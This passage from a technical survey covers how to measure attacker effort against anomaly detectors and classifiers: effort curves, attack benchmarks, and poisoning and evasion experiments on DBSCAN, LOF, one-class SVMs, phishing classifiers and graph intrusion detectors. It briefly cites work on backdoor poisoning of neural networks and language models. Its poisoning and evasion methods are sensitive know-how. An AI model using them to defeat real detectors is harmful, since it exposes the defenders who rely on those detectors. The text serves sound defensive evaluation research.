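| Area up to budget 10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | A |
| Never evaded up to budget 10 | 0% | 0% | Equal |

The minimum is the right summary if any of the ten attacks would serve the attacker's purpose, because the attacker can then pick the one that is easiest to disguise. However, it depends on a single attack, so one odd record in the sample can determine it. The median describes an attacker who needs one particular attack to pass and cannot choose which. It depends only on where the curve crosses 50%, so A's median would still be 9 even if its four weak attacks took no effort to disguise.

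The area uses the whole curve. Divided by the largest budget, it equals an average of the costs in which no attack counts for more than $b_{\max}$:

$$\frac{1}{b_{\max}}\int_0^{b_{\max}} S(b)\,db = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\min(\mathrm{MEC}(x_i),\, b_{\max})}{b_{\max}}.$$

For A and a largest budget of 10, this is $(4 \times 1 + 6 \times 9)/100 = 0.58$. The area is also the chance of stopping an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $b_{\max}$. A defender's actual attackers may have very different budgets. The ranking can also depend on $b_{\max}$. In the example, B has the larger area for any largest budget between 1 and 6, and A has the larger area for any above 6. The share never evaded also depends on the largest budget. With a largest budget of 8 instead of 10, it would be 60% for A and still 0% for B.

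Summarizing an effort curve by a single point can also be badly misleading. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) ranked methods of fooling a classifier of handwritten digits by the size of the change each needed to push the classifier's accuracy below 1%. Methods that never pushed it that low were assigned an infinite value. Two well-known methods, DeepFool and FAB, brought accuracy close to zero with hardly any change to the images, but ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 because they didn't bring it below 1%. The paper concluded that a measure should cover the whole range of budgets.

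### Why measured curves are usually optimistic

A search that tries disguises in order of increasing effort finds the true minimum effort. Allagan and colleagues could search this way because each website in their data has only 30 features with three possible values. With thousands of features, or features that vary continuously, the evaluator has to try promising changes and stop after a while. The lowest effort found this way is only an upper bound on the minimum, so the measured curve may lie above the true one.

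Suppose the search against detector A misses the four disguises that take 1 unit of effort and finds others that take 6. A's measured curve then stays at 100% up to a budget of 6 and at 60% up to 9, which puts it at or above B's at every budget. A now does better than B on every row of the table except the share detected at a budget of 2 and the share never evaded, where the two are equal. Neither detector has changed, and A's results improved only because the evaluator searched less well against it.

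The error may be small if the problem is simple. When Allagan and colleagues limited their search to 50 probes per website, their results overstated the share still detected at a budget of 2 by at most eight percentage points. Measured curves can also be too low if the search uses changes that no real attacker could make. But once the action set is right, a better search can only lower the curve.

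### How near searches come to the best known result

The true minimum effort is usually unknown, so researchers compare each search method, which they call an attack, with the best result that any method has found. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, where a disguise is a change to the image that makes the classifier mislabel it, and effort is the size of the change.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes a benchmark of this kind called AttackBench, which ran 102 methods on nine neural networks and two image datasets. AttackBench limits how many queries each method can make, where a query is one run of the network, either forwards to get its output or backwards to work out which small changes would affect that output most. It keeps the smallest successful change each method finds, whereas many software libraries return the last one. It then takes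 the smallest change any method found for each image and draws the best known curve from these.

A method's score, its optimality, depends on how close its own curve comes to the best known one. Let $h$ be the height at which the curves start and $b_0$ the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. If $R$ is the area under the method's curve up to $b_0$, and $R^*$ is the area under the best known curve, then

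$$\text{optimality} = \frac{h b_0 - R}{h b_0 - R^*}.$$

For the flawed search against detector A, $h = 1$, $b_0 = 9$, $R = 7.8$ and $R^* = 5.8$, so its optimality is $1.2/3.2$, or 37.5%. The search found the correct effort for six of the ten attacks, but those six were the ones that required the most effort. AttackBench averages optimality scores over networks to rank the methods.

Cinà and colleagues found that APGD, a widely used attack method, scored 90.9% on one image collection when run from one software library and 26% when run from another. They say that such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the quantity the method tries to maximise. An evaluator who used the second library would have got a curve that greatly overstated robustness, and readers could not have spotted the problem from the method's name alone.

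Combining methods works better than choosing the best one. Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 methods from parts of existing ones and tested them on seven datasets, including images, phishing sites, network intrusions and malware. No method was best at every budget. Their combined curve uses whichever single method does best at each budget. AttackBench's curve uses the best result for each image, so it can be lower still. If one method can disguise five of ten attacks with 1 unit of effort and another can disguise the other five with the same effort, either method alone leaves 50% detected at that budget, but using the better result for each attack leaves none.

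In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) examine how many queries a combination of search methods needs. They chose combinations using 17 image classifiers and tested them on 13 others, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. As the total rose from 4,000 to 12,000, average optimality on the 13 test classifiers rose from 97.8% to 98.9% when effort was measured as the sum of all changes, from 98.8% to 99.6% when it was measured as straight-line distance, and from 99.3% to 99.6% when it was measured as the largest change to any one value.

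Small gains in the score like these can hide a large change in part of the curve. For one classifier, optimality rose from 96.6% to 98.8% when effort was the sum of changes. At the budget researchers normally use for this measure, the share of images it still labelled correctly fell from 7.0% to 4.4%, a drop of more than a third. AutoAttack, the standard testing tool, can be further off. At the usual straight-line distance, another classifier still labelled 20.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but 15.5% under the 12,000-query combination. That was the widest gap among the 13 classifiers for this distance, and the average was 1.5 points.

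An optimality near 100% does not mean that the curve is near the truth, because the comparison is only with other methods in the pool. If no method had found the 1-unit disguises against detector A, the flawed search would have scored 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also use only gradient-based methods, which calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input. Such methods don't work properly on systems whose output changes in jumps, such as isolation forests. The scoring procedure can be applied to anomaly detectors, since it needs only one effort value per attack and method, but the high scores may not carry over to them.

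More searching can only lower a curve, so a short first test can save time. Scionis and colleagues propose testing a new defence with 4,000 queries and rejecting it without further testing if its curve is already below the 12,000-query curve of an established one. This is sensible for everyday use, but it does not prove that the new defence is weaker. The established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better search might bring it below the new one's. Proving the ranking would require a lower bound for the established defence, from either an exhaustive search or a theorem.

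### When curves cross

If one detector's curve is at least as high as another's at every budget, that detector does at least as well on the minimum, the median and the area. The measures in the table disagree because the curves of A and B cross at a budget of 4.

Curves measured on real classifiers cross too. In one pair that Scionis and colleagues tested, the first classifier labels 70.3% of images correctly at the usual straight-line distance and the second 58.9%. At larger distances the order reverses, and the second has slightly more area under its curve over the whole range. AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets suggest that crossings are common. For straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 classifiers of small photographs moved at least five places. A classifier's curve must cross another's for each place it moves, so, ties aside, at least 43 of the 190 possible pairs must cross. All ten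 classifiers of larger photographs moved at least two places when effort was measured as the largest single change.

Some of these crossings may have little to do with evasion. The curves in the image studies start at each classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, so a classifier that is less accurate but harder to fool starts below a more accurate one that is easier to fool, then overtakes it. Effort curves for detectors all start at 100% because they leave out attacks that the detector misses even when unaltered. This removes crossings caused by different starting points, but not crossings like the one between A and B.

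When two curves cross, the result to report is the budget at which they cross. Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers by area so that nobody has to choose a budget. However, they note that area does not show whether a defence is strong against small changes or large ones, and they recommend considering where on the curve robustness matters for the intended use.

### What makes a comparison unfair

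Dropping the attacks that a detector misses can improve its curve even when the detector has become worse. Suppose detector A's threshold rises a little, and it no longer flags the four attacks that took 1 unit to disguise. Those four leave its sample, so even if the other six now take only 8 units to disguise instead of 9, its curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 8.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) deals with this by taking nine versions of a malware detector, which learns from labelled examples as the phishing classifiers do, and testing them only on files that all nine flag. This left between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the false alarm rate. The version that misses the most files largely determines which ones remain. The remaining files, which every version flags with confidence, are probably harder to disguise than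 malware in general. Adding another weak detector would shrink the set again and change the results for all the others.

A common set also hides what each detector misses. One of the nine versions was trained on disguised copies of both old and new malware, and 3% of attacks using that disguising method got past it. Another, trained only on disguised copies of the new malware, let through 5%. But the first version's detection rate for unaltered malware dropped by 32 to 44%, depending on the false alarm rate, while the second's dropped by at most 4%. Effort curves should therefore be reported with each detector's detection rate on unaltered samples.

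Detectors that use the same cut-off can have different false alarm rates. Allagan and colleagues flagged a site when a classifier put its probability of being phishing above 0.5, so their four classifiers could have had four different rates. Li and colleagues instead set every version's threshold on the same harmless files, at false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Using several rates is wise because a ranking at one may not hold at another. In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) tested four kinds of anomaly detector, including local outlier factor, isolation forest and the one-class SVM, with various settings, and ranked them by the share of unaltered anomalies they detected at false alarm rates of 1% and 5%. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order, which implies that about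 one pair in six swapped places.

Matching detectors' false alarm rates becomes difficult at the very low rates that some users need. Experts told Škvára and colleagues that antivirus software can tolerate false alarms on at most about one file in 10,000. If the threshold were set using 10,000 harmless files, a single unusual file would determine it. Rates that match in the laboratory may also differ in use, because normal data change over time and may raise one detector's false alarm rate more than another's.

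The search may also suit one algorithm better than another. If the evaluator uses only a gradient-based search, an isolation forest will look far more robust than an autoencoder, because such a search works well on the autoencoder. In malware detection, this effect can be large. MalGuise reroutes some of a program's function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect, so the program still does the same thing. It got more than 90% of files past one detector, but only 13% past the one that Li and colleagues studied. A gradient method that altered the detector's input directly got 100% past the same detector. The gradient method has a larger action set because it does not have to produce a working program, but MalGuise's low figure clearly did not show that the detector was hard to evade in general.

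To compare detectors more fairly, evaluators can run every suitable method on every detector, add an adaptive attack for each detector, and keep the lowest effort found for each attack. This cannot make the searches equally good, because researchers have spent years improving gradient methods for neural networks and have less experience with other detectors. Allowing the same number of queries for each detector does not make up for that difference.

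Averages that include only successful disguises can also mislead. If an improved version of detector A makes the six hardest attacks impossible to disguise, the average effort per successful disguise falls from 5.8 to 1, although the detector is stronger. Allagan and colleagues report a real case in which three classifiers completely resisted 17 to 19% of attacks while the median effort for the rest stayed at 2. Their area measure includes failures, so it reflects the improvement in A, rising from 0.58 to 0.64 for budgets up to 10. However, counting failures as very high effort also makes a detector look stronger when the search was simply too weak to find a disguise.

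Cost weights are the hardest part to justify. Suppose that every 1-unit disguise against A consists of the same single edit, that all other disguises against A take at least 9 units of effort, and that the disguises against B do not use this edit. If the evaluator assigns the edit 5 units instead of 1, the disguises against A take 5 and 9 units, and A is at least as robust as B at every budget. The ranking depends on whether the edit is assigned more or less than 4 units. The same problem arises when effort is a distance, since each way of measuring distance is a choice of weights. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 classifiers of small photographs by area. The classifier that ranked first when distance was measured by the largest single change ranked 16th when it was measured in a straight line, largely because its developers had trained it to resist the first kind of change.

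Some kinds of effort have no common unit. Sheatsley and colleagues multiply computing time by a weight for how much the attacker cares about time, add the result to the size of the change, and try 20 values of the weight. An evaluator can do the same with any uncertain weight and report where the ranking changes. Each set of weights requires a new search, because the disguise that takes the least effort may be different. Varying the weights shows how much the conclusion depends on them, but choosing the right ones requires evidence about attackers.

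### What a report has to state

A reader can use an effort curve only if the report gives the false alarm rate and the number of normal records the evaluator used to set it. The report also has to include where the attacks came from, what share of them each detector flags before any changes, which changes the attacker may make, and how much effort each change counts as. It should name the search methods and the software version, give the limit on queries or time, and make clear whether a failure means that no disguise exists or that the search ended without finding one. If two curves cross, the report should give the effort level where they do.

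A report of an effort curve should also give the number of attacks tested, because small samples produce uncertain curves. If a detector still catches six out of ten attacks at some budget, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If it catches 180 out of 300, the interval is roughly 54% to 66%. These intervals cover only sampling error and assume that the attacks are a random selection of those the defender cares about. A larger sample does not help if the attacks are of the wrong kind. Škvára and colleagues found that comparisons of anomaly detectors are uninformative when the anomalies in the test differ in kind from those the detector will encounter in use.

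The most useful thing to publish is the full list of effort values, one for each pair of attack and detector. Readers can then redraw the curves for a different effort limit, leave out attacks that don't concern them, or calculate whichever summary suits their decision.

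## Experiments that count the poisoned data needed to fool a detector

Bhargava ran experiments to count the poisoned records needed to fool DBSCAN, local outlier factor (LOF) and the one-class SVM, three detectors that the proofs about poisoning do not cover. The aim was to tell defenders how few poisoned records would hide an attack they had not yet seen.

The data came from five public collections: two of network traffic (KDD Cup '99 and CICIDS2017) and one each of card payments, measurements of Yahoo's online services, and medical records of thyroid patients. Bhargava drew 700 normal records at random from each collection to train the detectors. The attacks were ten instances of each of nine types of anomaly, five of which came from KDD Cup '99. In every test, one attacker tried to make the detector accept one of these 90 attacks, unaltered, by planting other records in the training data.

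Bhargava considered two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the algorithm, its settings and the general distribution of the training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the training data itself.

### Building a chain to a cluster

A DBSCAN cluster contains every record within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its core points. A core point is a record with at least $\alpha$ records, including itself, within that distance. To hide an attack at distance $d$ from the nearest cluster, the attacker plants a chain of core points, spaced $\varepsilon$ apart, on the straight line from the cluster to the attack. The cluster then grows along the chain until it includes the attack.

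Each core point needs $\alpha$ records around it, but two neighbouring core points can share the records that lie between them. One group of $\alpha$ records is therefore enough for two core points, and Bhargava puts the number of planted records at

$$|A| = \alpha \left\lceil \frac{d}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For three of the KDD attack types, the settings were $\alpha = 30$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. If an attack lies 1.2 from the cluster, the chain has core points at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Three core points take two groups, so the attacker plants 60 records, or 8.6% of 700.

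This is more than the attacker needs. The last core point is in the same place as the attack, but the attack only has to be near a core point. Suppose the attacker spreads 30 records between 0.4 and 0.8 from the cluster. Each is within 0.4 of all the others, so all 30 are core points. The first is within reach of the cluster's edge, and the last is within reach of the attack. If the record at the cluster's edge is a core point, these 30 planted records are enough, which is 4.3% of 700. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the least effort rather than an exact value.

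An attacker with perfect knowledge can also use stray normal records that already lie in the gap. Bhargava estimates their number by assuming that distances from the cluster's centre follow a bell curve and counting the records more than two standard deviations out on one side. With 700 records, that is at most about 16. However, the calculation ignores direction, and when the data have many features, most stray records probably lie outside the gap and do not help the attacker.

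Bhargava compared both predictions with the number of records that a step-by-step search needed on the real data. The formula for limited knowledge always overestimated this number, while the prediction for perfect knowledge was close. A defender can't apply either one directly to a future attack, because $d$ is unknown, and has to assume how far such attacks usually lie from normal data.

### Crowding the attack and moving the boundary

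To fool LOF, the attacker plants records near the attack until the area around it is as dense as the areas around its neighbours. A full set of fake neighbours (20 with Bhargava's settings) is always enough, and the attacker needs fewer if some normal records are already close enough to help. The planted records must also stay far enough from the normal records to avoid raising the normal records' density, which would make the attack look sparse again.

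The poisoning attack on the one-class SVM exploits $\nu$, the cap on the share of training records outside the boundary. If the attacker plants enough records that are more unusual than the attack they want to hide, the SVM can't leave them all outside, and the boundary must move outwards. Bhargava uses this to bound the effort at about $\nu n$ records for a training set of size $n$. With $\nu = 0.02$ and 700 training records, the bound is 14.

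An attacker with perfect knowledge can do better by calculating where the next planted record would move the boundary furthest towards the attack. The attacker adds that record, retrains a copy of the SVM and repeats the process until the copy accepts the attack. With a Gaussian kernel, the most flexible of the three kernels Bhargava tried, this took 4 records on average, compared with 6.3 for the simpler method of planting more unusual records.

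| | DBSCAN | LOF | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort, as a share of the training data | about 6% | 1.4% | 0.76% |
| The same in records, out of 700 | 42 | 10 | 5 |
| Share at which attacks succeeded | 5% for 80% success | 2.1% for 72% success | 1.14% for 100% success |

Bhargava gives LOF's average as both 1.4% and 7.6 records, but 7.6 records are only 1.1% of 700. The SVM's 0.76% is an average over three kernels, and the average for the Gaussian kernel alone is 0.57%. The 1.14% in the last row is also for the Gaussian kernel, but it is the amount of poison at which all ten attacks of a type succeed, averaged over attack types. The hardest of the ten attacks therefore determines the figure for each type, which ranged from 0.42% to 4.2%.

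In *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, a poster on the same attack, Bhargava and Clifton (2019) put the SVM's figure at 0.01% of the training data. With 700 records, that would be less than a tenth of one record. They may have meant a fraction of 0.01, or 1%, which would roughly agree with the dissertation.

### Does the ranking hold?

On these figures, fooling DBSCAN takes about eight times as much poison as fooling the SVM, due in large part to the settings. With $\alpha = 30$, DBSCAN needs 30 records to form a dense group anywhere, while LOF with 20 neighbours never needs more than 20 planted records. If $\alpha$ were 10 and $\varepsilon$ stayed the same, the formula would give 20 records for the attack at distance 1.2 instead of 60. But a lower $\alpha$ would also let more unaltered attacks through, so the defender would have to reduce $\varepsilon$, and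 the chain would then need more records. Bhargava reports DBSCAN results only for $\alpha = 30$, so the net effect of lowering it is unknown.

LOF similarly depends on the size of its neighbourhood. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, a 2025 paper that uses local outlier methods to find poisoned training images, reports that these methods need a larger neighbourhood as the share of poisoned images rises.

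Bhargava also excludes a way of poisoning DBSCAN that can take less effort. The attacker could plant about 30 records directly around the attack to form a new cluster, however far away the nearest normal cluster is. Bhargava calls this trivial and easy to detect because it adds a cluster. But DBSCAN itself doesn't raise an alarm when a new cluster appears, so only a defender who counts clusters is protected. The attack on LOF also uses much the same method. If the attacker may use it on DBSCAN, no attack needs more than about 4.3% of the training data, which is less than the reported average of 6%. DBSCAN would still rank first, but by a smaller margin.

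The order of LOF and the SVM is less certain. With a polynomial kernel, fooling the SVM took 8.7 poisoned records on average, compared with 7.6 for LOF. These averages cover different attacks, because the SVM with that kernel accepted some kinds of attack before any poisoning. The detectors' false alarm rates on the Yahoo data also differed, at 1% for DBSCAN, 3% for LOF and 0.9% for the Gaussian SVM. LOF would probably have been easier to fool if its rate had been as low as the others'.

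A larger training set could change the ranking. With the same settings and 70,000 normal records, 20 planted records would still be enough against LOF, and 30 around the attack against DBSCAN, but the SVM's upper bound would rise from 14 records to 1,400. A percentage measured on 700 records is therefore a poor guide to how easily a detector trained on millions can be fooled. The SVM wouldn't necessarily be harder to fool, since the optimised attack might still need only a few records, and a defender with so much data would probably raise $\alpha$.

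The sample of attacks is another weakness. Five of the nine types came from KDD Cup '99, whose traffic was already two decades old in 2019. The thyroid records involved no deliberate deception. Testing only ten instances per type also leaves wide margins of error. If one of the ten attacks succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

### Effort without a success rate

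Bhargava compared the optimised poisoning method for the Gaussian SVM with one that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published in 2012. Their method uses records chosen to increase the SVM's overall error, rather than to hide one particular attack. It hid about 56% of the 90 attacks, while Bhargava's hid all of them.

| Attack type | 2012 attack: success rate | 2012 attack: average records | Bhargava's attack: average records |
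|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 100% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| KDD: neptune | 90% | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Thyroid | 90% | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Yahoo | 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| KDD: nmap | 10% | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| CICIDS2017 | 10% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

The 2012 attack used fewer records on average in the last four rows, but its averages seem to include only the successes. On another KDD attack type, where it succeeded four times out of ten, its average was 6.25 records, which is a possible average of four whole numbers but not of ten. If so, its average of one record on CICIDS2017 comes from the one attack it hid and leaves out the nine it didn't. Bhargava's average of 5.9 covers all ten attacks, including those nine.

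This is the same distortion that affects averages over successful disguises, and it can make an unreliable attack look easy. An attacker who planted one record to fool the SVM on CICIDS2017 would probably fail, but a defender who saw only the averages might conclude that one is enough. The success rate therefore has to be reported with the effort. Counts for individual attacks would be better still, because they would show whether the 2012 method ever hid the same attack with fewer records, in which case Bhargava's counts are not the minimum.

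### What happens when the detector is a different one

Bhargava also trained each detector on the records planted to fool the other two. Averaged over the nine attack types, the attack succeeded this often:

| Records planted to fool | Success against DBSCAN | Success against LOF | Success against the Gaussian SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | – | 84% | 9% |
| LOF | 4% | – | 21% |
| Gaussian SVM | 8% | 43% | – |

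Records planted against DBSCAN usually fooled LOF as well, because they put more neighbours around the attack than LOF uses. They rarely fooled the SVM, even though the SVM attack needs only about a tenth as many records. Where the records go therefore matters more than how many there are, and a count of records doesn't include the work of placing them. Results also varied widely between types of attack, which the averages don't show. Records planted against LOF fooled the SVM in nine out of ten card frauds, but in none of the attacks of three KDD types.

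Bhargava concludes that defenders should combine different kinds of detector. That would help against an attacker who doesn't know about the second detector, but one who does could plant the records needed to fool each. If the two sets of records do not interfere, hiding an attack from both DBSCAN and the Gaussian SVM would take about 46 records on average, compared with 42 for DBSCAN alone. Bhargava did not test this.

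Monitoring the false alarm rate, as Kloft and Laskov recommend for centroid detectors, would not help much against Bhargava's attack, because it enlarges the accepted region instead of moving it. False alarms usually became rarer or stayed the same. For one KDD attack type, DBSCAN's false alarm rate fell from 2.4% to 1.4%.

Bhargava's own countermeasure for the SVM trains ten copies on random samples that leave out more of the records near the boundary, then combines their results by vote. It detected between 60% and 90% of the hidden attacks, depending on the type, but also raised the false alarm rate, in one case from 2.0% to 5.6%. The planted records in this test were not designed to get past the vote, so an attacker who knew about it might do better, though with more planted records.

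### Newer detectors and larger data sets

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven detectors on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They added real attack records to the normal training data in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of its size. The training data had about 277,000 normal records, so even 1% meant about 2,770 planted records. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

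| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the few directions in which normal data vary most and flags records that those directions describe poorly. LOF's F1 fell to about 0.40 with 1% of randomly chosen attack records, while the SVM's fell little even at 10%. Bhargava, however, had found the SVM slightly easier to fool than LOF.

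Both results can be right. Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise the planted records for any detector, and Bhargava's transfer results suggest that badly placed records hardly affect an SVM. They also reset every detector's threshold after poisoning, using clean data in which the attacks were labelled. This may undo much of the damage to an SVM, because Bhargava's attack works by moving the boundary. The random split of the records put LOF at a particular disadvantage, because attack records from almost the same moment could end up in both the training and the test data. An attack in the test data might then have near-copies as neighbours, which makes LOF accept it.

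Poisoning did not make the isolation forest worse, but with clean training data it already missed 42% of attack records, compared with 14% for LOF. Because 1% was the smallest amount tested, the experiment doesn't show how few poisoned records would have been enough to damage LOF. It measures the damage done by a set amount of poisoned data, whereas Bhargava measures the effort needed to reach a given result.

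The way poison reaches the training data can reverse how detectors rank. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination* (2018) found an autoencoder more stable than PCA, the opposite of the result on SWaT. The detectors in the 2018 study kept adapting to new data, and the autoencoder kept the poisoned share of its training data just under 2%. On SWaT, the researchers put the attack records directly into the training set, so no detector could keep them out.

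The lowest recent figure is from Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), who poisoned as little as 0.001% of the training data in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* to plant backdoors in neural networks that classify network connections. A backdoor makes the neural network accept attacks that carry a certain trigger, so the attacker has to be able to add the trigger to every later attack, whereas Bhargava's attacker cannot change the attack at all. The share is 760 times smaller than Bhargava's 0.76% for the SVM, but the number of records need not be smaller. In a training set of a million records, 0.001% is 10 records, twice as many as the SVM's 5.

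Whether to count poisoned records or their share of the training data depends on the system. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that for language models, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. The formulas for DBSCAN and LOF also give a number of records, as long as the settings stay the same, while the SVM's upper bound is a share. A study that reports both, along with the size of the training set, lets readers make either comparison.

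Neither unit measures how much effort the attacker needs to poison the records. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which concerns models that predict quantities, points out that many industrial sensors come from the same few suppliers and share the same weaknesses. Once an attacker can take over one sensor, taking over others requires almost no extra effort. The attacker may then do better to poison many records slightly than a few heavily, because small changes are harder to notice. An attack that poisons more records could therefore require less effort than one that poisons fewer.

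In other cases, the attacker may have to submit far more records than end up in the training set. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the defender retrains a malware detector only on the files that differ most from its earlier data. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless files, and only the most unusual of these get into the training set. If one in ten got in, an attack that needs 5 poisoned files would take 50 submissions.

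## Experiments that count the changes needed to disguise an attack

Evasion experiments count changes to the attack itself rather than records planted in the training data. The phishing study by Allagan and colleagues shows most clearly how to do this, because its search finds the true minimum, given the changes it assumes are possible and the effort it assumes each one takes. However, the study tests supervised classifiers, not anomaly detectors.

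### The cost of disguising a phishing site

Each feature of a website is suspicious, neutral or legitimate, and every move towards legitimate has a cost:

| Kind of feature | Examples | One step | From suspicious to legitimate | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | links on the page, security certificate | 1 | 2 | hours to days |
| Registration and indexing | length of domain registration, listing by Google | 3 | 6 | days to weeks |
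| Infrastructure | age of the domain, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 | weeks to months |

In a second, strict table, the attacker cannot make an infrastructure feature fully legitimate, because few phishing campaigns last long enough for that. Allagan and colleagues cite a measurement in which the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours.

The search always extends the version of the site with the lowest total cost so far, so the first version that the classifier accepts has the minimal evasion cost. It stops at a budget of 18 and took a median of 0.3 seconds per site.

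The four classifiers were logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and three methods that combine many decision trees (random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost). Their AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, ranged from 0.979 to 0.995. But the median attacker effort was 2 for all four, both on the 300 common test sites and on all the sites each classifier caught, so choosing common sites did not produce the tie.

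The tie is less exact than it looks, because the number of changes needed is always a whole number and usually very small. The upper quartile was 2 changes for logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees but 3 for random forest and XGBoost, so at least a quarter of the sites needed 3 or more changes to disguise them from random forest and XGBoost.

The classifiers also had the same weak points. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of all edits, depending on the classifier. For gradient-boosted trees, these were the certificate, where the page's links lead, and where its form sends what visitors type.

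Time is a meaningful measure of a phisher's effort, but adding up the effort assigned to each change can overstate the wait. A domain can age and gain traffic during the same weeks, yet two infrastructure changes count as twice the effort of one. A phisher who copies one template to many sites also has to edit its links only once. The effort values are therefore more believable for ranking edits than for calculating a total.

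### What the cost floor proves

Allagan and colleagues explain the similar results with a short theorem. Let $c_{\min}$ be the cost of the cheapest single edit, which is 1 in the table. Suppose that for a share $\alpha$ of the phishing sites a classifier catches, one edit at that cost is enough to get the site accepted. The minimal evasion cost of each of these sites is at most $c_{\min}$, because it is the lowest cost of any disguise and this is one of them. Therefore

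$$\Pr(\mathrm{MEC} \le c_{\min}) \ge \alpha .$$

If $\alpha$ is at least one half, the median cannot exceed $c_{\min}$ either. When the researchers trained the classifiers on only seven surface features, $\alpha$ was 0.62 and the median was 1, as the theorem requires.

With all 30 features, however, $\alpha$ was only 0.31. The theorem then guarantees that at least 31% of sites cost no more than 1 to disguise, but it does not constrain the median. The median of 2 comes from the search, which found that more than half the sites could be disguised at a cost of 2 or less.

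The theorem limits only classifiers that a low-cost edit already fools often, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given classifier is one of these. Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can raise the floor without a change of features or costs, but $\alpha$ depends on the classifier. A classifier that received all 30 features but gave no weight to the surface ones would have no disguises that cost 1, though it would probably make more mistakes on unaltered sites.

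### Changing the features and the costs

The researchers next retrained the classifiers on only eight features, mostly infrastructure. Accuracy fell from 93–97% to 87–90%, but the median effort needed to disguise an attack stayed at 2. Removing most of the easy edits made almost no difference because the eight features still included the certificate, and at least 97% of the disguises that took the least effort began by changing it.

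The strict cost table made more difference. With the same eight features and a budget of 18, the search failed to disguise 17% to 19% of sites against the three tree-based methods, but it disguised every site against logistic regression. The sites it failed to disguise already had certificates that looked legitimate, so the attacker could not improve the certificate and had to change the infrastructure instead. Under the ordinary table, nearly all of these sites could be disguised with a total of 4 or less. The failures under the strict table therefore depend on the assumption that no phisher will do a few weeks' work in advance.

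Allagan and colleagues also varied the costs for gradient-boosted trees with all 30 features. Doubling the cost of surface edits raised the median from 2 to 4, and quadrupling it raised the median to 8, but the same three features were still edited most. Halving or doubling the cost of infrastructure edits left the median at 2 because the lowest-cost disguises hardly used them. Randomly changing every cost by up to 20% did not change the median either. The median of 2 therefore mostly reflects the cost assigned to a surface edit, while the list of features worth editing is fairly stable.

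The data set, published in 2015, lacks many signals that modern detectors use, such as visual similarity to a known brand. A newer detector may be vulnerable to other easy edits, or to none.

### Hiding an intrusion behind extra connections

Some anomaly detectors for computer networks treat each computer as a point in a graph and each connection as a line, or edge, between two points. They learn which connections to expect and flag unexpected ones. An intruder who moves from one computer to another creates an edge that the detector may flag. Whether it does depends partly on the other connections around that edge, and the intruder can add more of these.

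*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) counts the changes needed to disguise an attack from three detectors, Argus, Euler and VGRNN. The attacker starts with a flagged connection and adds innocent-looking ones, which must also escape detection, until the detector stops flagging the original. This is a white-box attack, because the attacker uses the detector's inner workings to calculate which added connections help most.

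The four data sets were login and traffic records from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), a simulated company network (OpTC), a corrected version of the CICIDS2017 traffic that Bhargava used, and traffic from a large network with scripted attacks added (Campus). That makes twelve pairs of detector and data set. In four of them, the detector flagged no attack edge to begin with. This happened to all three detectors on Campus and to Euler on CICIDS2017. The other eight pairs gave these results:

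| Detector and data set | Attack edges flagged | Hidden with 2 added edges | With 10 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 of 440 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, LANL | 407 of 466 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 of 428 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 of 1,080 | 14.2% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 of 1,080 | 31.7% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 of 96 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% |
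| Argus, CICIDS2017 | 145 of 215 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGRNN, CICIDS2017 | 3 of 119 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

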